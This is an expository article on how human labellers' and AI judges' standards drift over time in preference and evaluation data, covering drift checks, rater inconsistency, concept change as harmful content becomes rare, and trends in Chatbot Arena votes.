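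## Paid labellers in model training

OpenAI's summarization project built a check for drift into its labelling in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues recognized that, as new labellers joined and existing ones gained experience, the project could see "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria labellers use to judge summaries. Labellers might then agree less often with the researchers, or start to favour some models' summaries more.

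### The same kind of comparison in most batches

In most batches, the team included comparisons between the reference summary, written by the post's author, and a summary from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The team tracked how often labellers preferred one to the other. A change in this rate would have suggested that labellers' preferences were changing, but it stayed roughly constant, within noise.

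This check can detect a change in priorities. Suppose the reference summaries are one unit better on coverage and the baseline summaries are one unit better on clarity. Labellers who give coverage a weight of 0.6 and clarity a weight of 0.4 rate the reference 0.2 points higher and choose it 55% of the time. If the weights swap, they choose it 45% of the time. With 400 such pairs in each batch, the difference between two batches has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a ten-point fall would be detectable but a three-point fall would not. Stiennon and colleagues summarize their result in one sentence and don't report how often labellers chose the reference, so it is unclear how small a drift they could have ruled out.

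The check would not detect a change in strictness that applied equally to both summaries in a comparison, because the change would cancel out. It would still affect the absolute scores that labellers also gave. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave a perfect overall score to 45% of summaries from the larger feedback-trained model, 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size and 23% of the reference summaries. Stricter labellers could have given fewer perfect scores in all three groups without changing the share in the check.

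The check also misses changes in how labellers judge a quality on which the baseline and reference summaries are alike. For example, the feedback-trained models learned to write longer summaries. If labellers had grown tired of long summaries, and the baseline and reference summaries were about equally long, the share would have stayed the same while judgments of the newer models changed. Repeating some comparisons involving the newer models would have tested for such changes.

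The baseline also changed. About a third of the labels behind the final reward model came from comparing a reference with a summary from one of six supervised models, which the team trained at different stages. A better baseline wins more often even if labellers' preferences stay the same, so only batches with the same baseline are directly comparable.

As a second safeguard, the team monitored how often labellers agreed with the researchers. They discussed difficult cases with labellers in a shared chat room, in office hours and on video calls. This probably kept labellers close to the researchers' standard, but the two groups could have drifted together. Discussion can also raise agreement. The researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons in the main test, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

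### What projects disclose about time and raters

To look for drift in someone else's data, a researcher needs the date of each label and an identifier for the labeller, which need not reveal their name. Published reports often give figures by batch instead. The *Llama 2* paper shows how weekly batch sizes and the mix of grades changed, and Meta's report on its social chatbots shows how well reward models predicted later batches. Stiennon and colleagues list which models supplied the summaries for each successive reward model. Batch figures can show that the labels changed, but not whether individual labellers changed.

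According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, public datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually omit what a rater had read earlier, how long they had been working and when they took breaks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied consistency using two less common datasets because the more widely used ones lack the repeated items or timing information the study needed.

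The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. However, an outside auditor can do little to check for drift without repeated items and rater identifiers.

### Agreement between labels made at different times

One recent project did release a timestamp for every label. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, which is spoken in southern Africa. After a short training phase, the students worked through seven main batches. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

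Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The version used here is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With five possible labels, chance agreement is 20%, so a kappa of 0.65 means two annotators agreed on about 72% of tweets. The table groups the tweets by the time between the first and last of their three labels.

| Time from first to last label | Tweets | Kappa | Implied agreement between two annotators |
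|---|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Agreement drops sharply after the first minute, stays level up to a day, and then drops again, which doesn't look like a gradual drift in each person's standard. Three people labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, so they were probably going through the batch together. They couldn't see one another's labels, but they may have talked, and the researchers on OpenAI's project agreed far more often after discussion.

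The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the time between labels from other differences between batches. The three labels on a tweet were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the last, so anything else that changed between March and May could explain part of the fall in agreement. Agreement fell most steeply in the fifth batch, which coincided with assignment deadlines and tests, and the last batch ran into preparation for the end of the semester.

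Two annotators also began to give the same label many times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot. Longer runs could also appear if the later tweets were more alike. Speed doesn't seem to explain the decline in agreement, because the annotators sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Tweet length also made little difference.

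Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators complete each batch within a limited period. This may raise agreement without making anyone's standard more stable. The project would have had to show annotators some old tweets again to find out whether their individual standards had changed.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of antithesis in research papers, used hidden repeats to check the consistency of its two annotators. They gave the same label both times to 61 and 67 of their 80 repeats. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was steady within each of the two batches but jumped between them. The batches were labelled on different days, and the second came after an analysis of the first, which could have influenced the annotator. A project that looks only for a smooth trend might miss such a jump.

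### The same person gives the same answer another score

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs in which one person had rated very similar exchanges. In 136 of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. To exclude differences in the text, the researchers narrowed these to 44 cases with exactly the same prompt, answer and model. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average, and by as much as 90.

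One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified this and 24 other cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person probably had no real preference but gave a score because the task required one. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases suggested inattention or confusion, and one suggested a real but unsettled opinion.

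These cases show that the same person can give identical text very different scores, but not how often this happens, because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases. The surrounding conversation could also explain some of the differences. A person may score "You're welcome!" highly after useful advice and poorly after bad advice, even though the matched exchange is the same. Without the order and timing of the scores, it is impossible to tell a lasting change in someone's standard from random inconsistency.

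Inconsistency may still distort an average. The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge prompts harmless. However, a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may produce part of this link. Filtering for consistency would then remove lenient raters along with careless ones. In OpenAI's summarization project, leaving out labellers who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

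### Accuracy within a single session

If a task has a correct answer, researchers can measure a decline in performance directly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) analysed CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers sorted small photographs into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Each worker labelled 200 photographs in sequence, with ten attention checks in between. Average accuracy was 94.9%.

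Eighteen workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so harder images weren't the cause. Nine of the eighteen passed the attention checks, so a project that relied on these checks would have kept their labels.

The declines took different forms. One worker labelled about 120 images almost perfectly and then deteriorated sharply. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% halfway through and then recovered completely. Comparing the first and second halves only partly captures this temporary drop.

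Eighteen workers are 0.7% of the total, and in a group this size a few might show such a drop by chance. Counting the workers who improved by more than 10 points would help to show how many of the drops were due to chance. The results also measure accuracy rather than standards, and a tired worker can mislabel a cat as a dog without changing their idea of what a cat is.

The distinction is less clear when people decide whether something is serious enough to report. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists may have become less accurate, or they may have needed less evidence to call a scan suspicious. In the second case, they should also have caught more cancers. Researchers therefore need both the false-alarm rate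 and the miss rate to distinguish a loss of accuracy from a changed threshold.

### Stress as a shared influence

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions can shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction. They call a lasting change in a labeller's condition during annotation a "rater state shift". They suggest that labellers under sustained stress may favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice. A reward model would learn this preference and pass it on to the language model.

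Labellers' stress could come from the preference work itself, when prompts concern abuse, violence or self-harm. It could also come from earlier safety labelling, since the same contractors may supply people for both kinds of work. A shift in ratings after distressing prompts within a session would suggest that the preference work is the source, while a shift that depends on a labeller's previous assignments would suggest that the stress carried over.

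Nobody has measured this hypothesized effect. The evidence for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on people who rank chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that labellers' preference for validating answers rises with their exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires companies' internal records. The other four concern the trained models. For example, the emotional style should be strongest in answers about trauma and loneliness, and weak in answers to neutral questions.

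The proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts of four kinds, collect at least five answers to each and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The planned pilot would use three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model. Another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for newly generated answers in Tulu 3's training, so the pilot can test whether the measurements work but not whether stress affects human labellers.

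Researchers could test the cause more directly by asking labellers to judge the same pairs after neutral material and after distressing material, in random order. Such a study would need ethical review because it could harm participants.

### Why a shared shift survives averaging

Suppose labellers would normally choose the more validating of two answers 50% of the time, and stress raises this to 65%. If 20% of the labels come from stressed people, the expected share is

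0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%

More labels bring the observed share closer to 53%, not 50%, even if the labellers work independently.

A reward model that fits the 53% exactly scores the validating answer 0.12 points higher. Further training can amplify this small lead. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength λ, a lead of d points multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer instead of the other by exp(d / λ) at the theoretical optimum. Stiennon and colleagues used a strength of 0.05 for their final models, at which a lead of 0.12 would multiply the odds by about 11, although real training may stop well short of this optimum.

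Correlation between labels causes a separate problem. It doesn't change the expected share, but it makes the observed share less precise. If every pair of labels has the same correlation ρ, then n labels carry as much information about the average as

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent labels. For 1,000 labels with a correlation of 0.01, this gives 1,000 / 10.99, or about 91. Even 10,000 labels would be worth only 99, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

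Even a correlation of 0.01 between labels can reflect a noticeable shared influence. Suppose the chance of choosing the validating answer averages 50% but varies from day to day for all labellers together, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The correlation between two labels from the same day is then 0.05² / 0.25 = 0.01. If a project collects all 1,000 labels on one day, its estimate of the long-run share of validating answers has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for independent labels.

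Spreading the work over 20 days, with 50 labels a day, raises the effective number of labels to about 670 if the daily changes are unrelated. This conflicts with the advice to label each batch within a short period. Labelling quickly may improve agreement, but it gives the labellers' temporary condition more influence. Spreading the work can't remove a shift that lasts for the whole project.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a larger correlation in their example. If 1,000 labellers work in five groups of 200, with one label each and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the effective number of labellers is 48. The 0.1 is illustrative, and the true correlation among preference labellers is unknown.

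### Has the system changed, or the judge?

When ratings of a product fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li's *Who Drifted* presents a method for telling these apart when the judge is an AI model, using two tests run side by side. The main test checks whether scores on new answers are falling. In the main experiments, a cheap AI judge scores every answer and a stronger one scores about 30% of them. In the anchor test, the stronger judge regularly re-scores a stored set of old, human-rated answers, so a decline in the product can't affect these scores.

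The anchor test works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each re-scoring, bets that the gap between the judge's score and the human rating has moved in a particular direction from its original average. For a bet that the gap has risen,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (current gap − original gap))

If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so wealth doesn't grow on average. The chance that wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often someone checks. Five criteria and two directions make ten series of bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

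Suppose the judge becomes more lenient by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li halves the differences to keep the gaps between 0 and 1, so the gap rises by 0.1. If this happened on every anchor, a constant bet of 1 would multiply wealth by 1.1 each time, and wealth would pass 100 after 49 anchors. Real scores vary, so wealth would rise and fall.

A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so the main test may raise an alarm first. Li's method therefore waits for a set number of further answers, called the guard window. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the window ends, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system. If both have changed, it should point to the judge, because the main test's scores are no longer reliable.

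Li tried three changes to the judge. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored more leniently on average. The second kept the original judge but added instructions to mark strictly and choose the lower score when unsure between two. The third lowered the scores by 0.25 and added noise. Each run contained 1,200 answers, and the change came after the first 300. The table shows how often the method correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge when only the judge had changed. The summaries and their human ratings came from OpenAI's summarization project.

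| Change in the judge | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25 | 60 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

The method attributed a change to the judge in only 2 of 60 runs on each dataset when nothing had changed. It was less reliable at detecting a real decline in the system, which it identified in 41 of 60 runs with chatbot answers and 56 of 60 with summaries.

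The result for the lenient model is a weaker test of attribution than it seems. The main test detects only falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them, so there was little risk of wrongly attributing the change to the system. The stricter instructions were a harder test. In 120 runs on chatbot answers, including runs in which the system had also declined, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 91 with a guard window of 50 answers and in 110 with a window of 300.

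The method can be misleading when there are too few anchors. With 50 anchors, re-scored after every twenty answers, it wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of the 60 runs where only the judge's scores had been artificially lowered. This happened because evidence accumulated faster in the main test than in the check on the anchors.

### Using the test with people

Li tested only AI judges, and human labellers would need a different set-up. The AI judge scored every anchor once before monitoring began, and the method used those scores as an exact baseline. A person's first ratings include some random inconsistency, so the baseline may be slightly wrong. That error would look like a small permanent shift, and given enough time the test would probably raise a false alarm. A project with human labellers would need to collect repeated ratings at the start or use a test that allows for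 uncertainty in the baseline.

Detecting the more lenient model on chatbot answers typically took 498 answers after the change, or about 100 anchor scores. An AI judge can score the same anchor many times without recalling its last answer, but labellers remember, so they would need a large supply of anchors, each seen only rarely. In Li's main set-up, one in five answers was an additional anchor check, whereas pre-marked scripts typically make up about 5% of a British examiner's work.

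A single test for the whole workforce could miss labellers who drift in opposite directions. Testing people separately avoids this but requires stronger evidence from each. With 50 labellers and five criteria, keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 10% raises the wealth needed for an alarm from 100 to 5,000. In the example with steady winnings, reaching 5,000 takes 90 anchors per person instead of 49.

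To monitor comparative verdicts continuously, a project could apply the same betting method to OpenAI's check, using stored pairs of summaries and betting on whether labellers' choices have moved from their original split. This would still miss a change in strictness that affects both summaries equally, so the project would also need to re-score single answers.

Li treats the stored human ratings as the reference and any movement away from them as a fault in the AI judge. With human labellers, an alarm may instead mean that reading more answers has taught them to notice real flaws. The test can detect a difference between their old and new standards, but the developers have to decide which standard the model should learn.

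## Raters whose criteria change as they read

Reading and grading answers can change a rater's standard even if the instructions and the model stay the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) describe one form of this, "criteria drift", in which people add or reinterpret criteria as they grade. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

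### Needing criteria to grade, and grades to find criteria

EvalGen suggests criteria in plain language, and the developer edits them. For each criterion, a language model then writes several candidate checks, either as short programs or as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with these marks.

Nine practitioners who had built language-model applications used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Most of them kept the task in which a model had tried to name up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets.

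Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a rule that the names the model extracted should be proper nouns. At first they marked an output bad if even one name wasn't a proper noun. After seeing many mixed outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns.

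A small change in a criterion, such as from "all" to "most", can have a large effect on the results. Suppose each extracted name has an 80% chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others. An output with three names then has a 51% chance of passing if all must be proper nouns, and a 90% chance if most must be. Adding a new criterion is reconceptualization, but moving from "all" to "most" is closer to recalibration, because the same output can get a better mark.

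Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but discovered many of those criteria only by grading. One participant noticed that some outputs contained hashtags while others turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether the second was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," they said. Two people chose to grade five to ten outputs before writing any criteria and found this useful. But participants who graded first still refined their criteria later, and some people went back to change earlier grades.

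One participant instead twice marked an output bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. These labels reflect a standard the participant no longer held.

It is unclear whether raters' criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues suspect that they may not, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones left open. However, people probably learn fastest in their first 40 minutes on an unfamiliar task, so the study can't show how much a labeller's criteria change after six months. A new model version could make criteria change again by producing kinds of output that raters haven't seen.

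### Drift, or criteria that fit only a few outputs?

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the two stages that EvalGen's users had mixed. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received nutrition advice or help with mathematics. For each of three requests to a chatbot, participants read the request and wrote criteria for a good answer before seeing any answers. They then read three answers from different models and could revise or add criteria.

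All the groups kept writing criteria after they saw the answers, but the topics changed. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The number of criteria that the chatbot should ask the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 each to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed participants' attention. But a lower count in the second stage doesn't mean the topic had become less important, because a dietitian who had already written a criterion had no need to write it again.

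Raters added some criteria to correct mistakes in the answers. When an answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a rule against both. Raters took other criteria from features of the answers. After one answer began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to give their verdict right away. Criteria from experts, lay users and AI models also became more alike after all three groups had seen the same answers.

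Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether this is real criteria drift or something like overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere. Their study can't settle the question because every participant saw the same three answers to each request. A second group that read different answers would help. If both groups added a rule against unsafe diets, the rule would probably reflect their expertise, but if only one group demanded an early verdict, that preference probably came from the answers it had read. A third group that only thought for another 15 minutes would show how many new criteria came from the extra time.

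### The same texts before and after a long task

Unlike those two studies, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) had people grade the same outputs again after long practice. Its 25 participants labelled techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Ten were experts in psychology or communication, and the other fifteen were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again. The repeated dialogues, 150 across all participants, were anchor items.

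The number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but annotators changed many of them. On average, they kept a given technique 65% of the time. In the last round, they used "labeling" 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often. The most common swap was from "liking" to "labeling". Random inconsistency alone would probably not produce such a large shift in one direction.

Agreement between annotators barely changed. Markiewicz and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

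| Group | Agreement with others, first round | Agreement with others, last round | Agreement with own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |

The overall rise was not statistically significant. The raters' low agreement with their own earlier labels reflects both learning and ordinary inconsistency, and another labelling round soon after the last would have helped to separate the two.

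Annotators' ratings of their own competence rose by 0.57 standard deviations and their confidence by 0.39. Their average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9. Experts described an average of 3.3 possible consequences of giving in to the influence per dialogue, up from 2.3, while non-experts' average stayed at about 2.5. The experts may have broadened their idea of harm, or they may have become better at putting into words what they had already noticed.

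Markiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the later labels were better for training. They gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and measured how much its labels overlapped with the annotators' on the main set, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.521 with examples from the first round and 0.536 with examples from the last. Fine-tuning a smaller model gave a similarly small gain, from 0.268 to 0.275.

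The researchers interpret this as a sign of better data, but the same annotators labelled the main set after the first round, so it isn't an independent check. If their standard changed early in the project and then held steady, labels from the last round would match the main set better even if the new standard was no more accurate. The researchers also held a calibration session after the first round to answer questions. They avoided discussing example texts, but the session could still have caused some of the change. The study is good evidence that the annotators' labels changed systematically, but weaker evidence that the labels improved.

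### When the thing to be found becomes rare

A rater's standard can also change with how often certain kinds of item appear. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. The students saw one dot at a time. For some participants, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For others, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while those who saw a constant share didn't change.

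The team ran seven experiments. The numbers of participants in the table include the comparison groups.

| Judgment | Participants | What the experimenters changed | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dot blue? | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| Is the dot blue? | 39 | Participants knew that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| Is the dot blue? | 91 | Some were told to stay consistent, with or without a possible $10 bonus | Widened |
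| Is the dot blue? | 37 | For some, the fall was sudden | Widened |
| Is the dot blue? | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| Is the face threatening? | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 84 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | More rejections of ambiguous proposals |

Telling participants to stay consistent didn't reduce the shift, and adding the bonus reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The last experiment is the closest to content labelling, because participants read short texts and made a moral judgment. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants became more likely to reject proposals like this one.

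Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online. When 51 participants got no feedback, they widened the category as blue dots became rarer, as in the original study. But when they learned after each dot whether their answer was correct, they narrowed it.

Lyu and colleagues think that people notice different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they notice that they are saying "blue" less often and may compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, an analysis of many visual search experiments, found that this shift toward caution is larger with feedback and with bigger drops in prevalence.

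Feedback can continue to affect judgments after it stops. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, participants judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who had just finished a round with feedback did not widen their criteria in the next round without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, also reports persistent effects of prevalence and feedback.

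Levari worked on both the original study and the replication by Lyu and colleagues, so more independent tests would be useful. FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, on a site that coordinates replications, lists the original study as a candidate and invites collaborators. No published test seems to have varied the share of harmful content that labellers see. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) instead studied how time and the language of the text affect the stability of hate-speech labels.

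### Labelling harmful outputs as a model improves

Safety training is supposed to make harmful outputs rare, so it creates the conditions of these experiments. Suppose labellers check 1,000 outputs from an early model, of which 200 are clearly harmful, 200 are borderline and 600 are harmless. They flag all the clearly harmful outputs and 20% of the borderline ones, or 240 in total. A later model produces only 20 clearly harmful outputs but still 200 borderline ones.

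| Labellers' behaviour with the later model | Clearly harmful outputs flagged | Borderline outputs flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard as before | 20 of 20 | 40 of 200 | 60 |
| Wider category | 20 of 20 | 120 of 200 | 140 |
| Narrower category | 18 of 20 | 10 of 200 | 28 |

If labellers keep the same standard, flagged outputs fall by 75%, from 240 to 60. The fall is only 42% if they widen the category, so the developer underestimates the progress. Widening the category also raises the share of borderline cases among the flags from 17% to 86%. Further training would then mostly push the model away from borderline outputs, and it might start refusing acceptable requests.

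The narrower category instead makes the model seem safer than it is, and labellers miss two clearly harmful outputs. Narrowing could happen if a project corrects labellers immediately after each item. Most labellers probably get much less feedback than that, so widening seems more likely. The sizes of the shifts in this example are invented.

Keeping the share of harmful outputs constant might prevent either shift. Adding 225 clearly harmful stored outputs to the later model's 1,000 would restore the original 20%. Levari and colleagues' comparison groups, who saw a constant share, give some reason to expect this to work. The stored outputs could also serve as anchors, along with some stored borderline cases, which are more likely to reveal a shift. However, labellers would have to read far more distressing material than the later model produces.

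Comparative verdicts would also reduce the problem, but the developer would still have to decide where harm begins.

### Rubrics with version numbers

Written rules often change for good reasons. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024), a paper on content moderation, explains that policies and their interpretation can change quickly in response to new product features, regulations and threats. Projects that number each version of their marking guide (rubric) and store that number with every label can distinguish the changes they asked for from those labellers made themselves.

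Changing the proper-noun rule between models can make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a better model raises the chance that each name is a proper noun from 80% to 85%. Its pass rate then rises from 51% to 61% under the "all" rule, or from 90% to 94% under the "most" rule. A developer who graded the old model with the first rule and the new model with the second would see a rise from 51% to 94%, almost all of it due to the change in the rubric.

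Version numbers also reduce the work of re-grading. The two rules disagree only on outputs with exactly two proper nouns out of three, which are 38% of the old model's outputs. If the project stored the reason for each bad grade, graders could re-grade only those outputs. However, if a labeller starts to read "all" as "most" without recording the change, the rubric will still be version 1, and only anchor items will reveal it.

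Shankar and colleagues suggest asking people to reassess earlier outputs after they update their criteria, as teachers do when they revise a grading scheme partway through a pile of assignments. The project should also keep the original grades, because overwriting them would destroy the evidence of how the standard changed.

Designers of newer tools treat changing criteria as a normal part of the work. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a system for people who write instructions for a language model. The system proposes difficult test cases, asks the user to explain what is wrong with a bad answer, and generates similar cases for the user to label. It keeps all the labels and uses them to test every later version of the instructions. In a controlled study with 16 people, the system led to more detailed instructions and larger test sets than a simpler tool.

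*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which scores texts by comparing them with one another and then derives criteria that the user can inspect and edit. Users can also score some texts themselves, and Attune measures its accuracy against those scores after each revision. An earlier prototype let users review previous versions and see what had changed.

Keeping old labels as tests prevents a revision to the instructions from undoing earlier progress without anyone noticing. But it can penalize a good revision. If a user marked ten mixed outputs bad under the "all" rule and now accepts them, instructions that match the user's current view will fail those ten tests. The tools would need to ask users from time to time whether they still agree with their old labels.

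### The case against freezing criteria early

A project can avoid much of this trouble by fixing its rubric at the start, much as Meta's social chatbot team kept its guidelines nearly constant. But people know least about a model's failures before they have read its outputs. If the dietitians had been unable to revise their criteria, they would have had no rule against paleo diets and carb cycling, and an answer that recommended them might have passed.

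However, a later standard isn't always better informed. The participants who watched blue dots become rare had learned nothing new about the colour blue. The two EvalGen users who relaxed their proper-noun rule may have realized it was too strict for the task, or they may have got used to a model that often broke it. It helps to ask for a reason for the change that would still apply if the outputs had been different. "Readers can still use a list with one exception" is such a reason, but "most outputs have an exception" isn't.

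Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, so that professional standards come first, and then review outputs for errors and omissions if time and money allow. A labelling project could do the same in a pilot, let its labellers practise on outputs that it won't use for training, and only then settle the first version of the rubric.

Later revisions can happen on set dates, so that all labels from one period follow the same rules. At each revision, labellers could grade a sample of old and new outputs under both versions. The new grades would be used for training, while comparing the old and new outputs under the old rules would show how much the model had improved by the original standard. This works only if labellers can still apply the old rules as they once did, which may be difficult after months of reading. Stored outputs with their original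 grades would give them examples to follow.

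## Chatbot Arena voters judging unchanged models

Annotators in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues relabelled dialogues for about a month. Visitors to Chatbot Arena have judged AI answers since April 2023, and some models stayed on the site unchanged for over a year. Chen and colleagues used 1,260,967 votes on such models, from May 2023 to August 2024, to test whether the public had become harder to please.

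### Four buttons

Visitors to Arena type any question and can continue the conversation before they vote for one of the two answers or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote.

According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's designers asked for comparisons because it is difficult to hold many different people to one grading rubric. Visitors who were unsure could choose "tie" or "both are bad". The "both are bad" option, which accounts for 17% of the votes, is an absolute verdict of the kind the system was designed to avoid.

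In Chen and colleagues' model, a voter rejects both answers when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

Here q₁ and q₂ are the quality the voter perceives in the two answers, and r is the voter's threshold. In the earlier example, the answers are worth 6 and 4 and the threshold is 5, so the first answer wins. That vote can change to "both are bad" in three ways. The threshold can rise above 6. The voter can read more closely, notice a mistake and judge the first answer to be worth 4.5 instead of 6. Or the model can write a worse answer, perhaps because the question is harder.

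Chen and colleagues call the first two changes pickiness because both happen in the voter. They had to rule out the third to attribute harsher votes to pickiness.

### Comparing each pair with itself

They first selected models that hadn't changed. A model counted if it was a dated version that its developer promised not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, or if its developer had published a fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They excluded product names that could later refer to a newer model. This left 106 models, which voters compared in 2,231 different pairs.

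The overall share of "both are bad" votes can't show whether voters' standards changed, because the mix of models kept improving. The table gives an invented example.

| Pair | Early votes | Early "both are bad" | Later votes | Later "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 500 | 10% | 900 | 15% |
| Two weak models | 500 | 30% | 100 | 35% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 17% |

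Voters became harsher about both pairs, but the total fell because strong pairs appeared more often. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each pair its own starting level:

chance of "both are bad" = level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

The estimate of β depends only on how votes on the same pair changed over time. It is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Allowing only for similarities between votes on the same pair would have given a standard error of 0.07. The 0.18 figure is larger because votes on different pairs also tended to move together from week to week, so a million votes contain much less information about a trend than a million independent ones would.

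### More rejections, but a steady ranking

The table shows how votes shifted on unchanged pairs. The last row includes only votes for one of the two answers, on pairs whose overall ratings differed by at least 20 points.

| Vote | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
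| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, if either does | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

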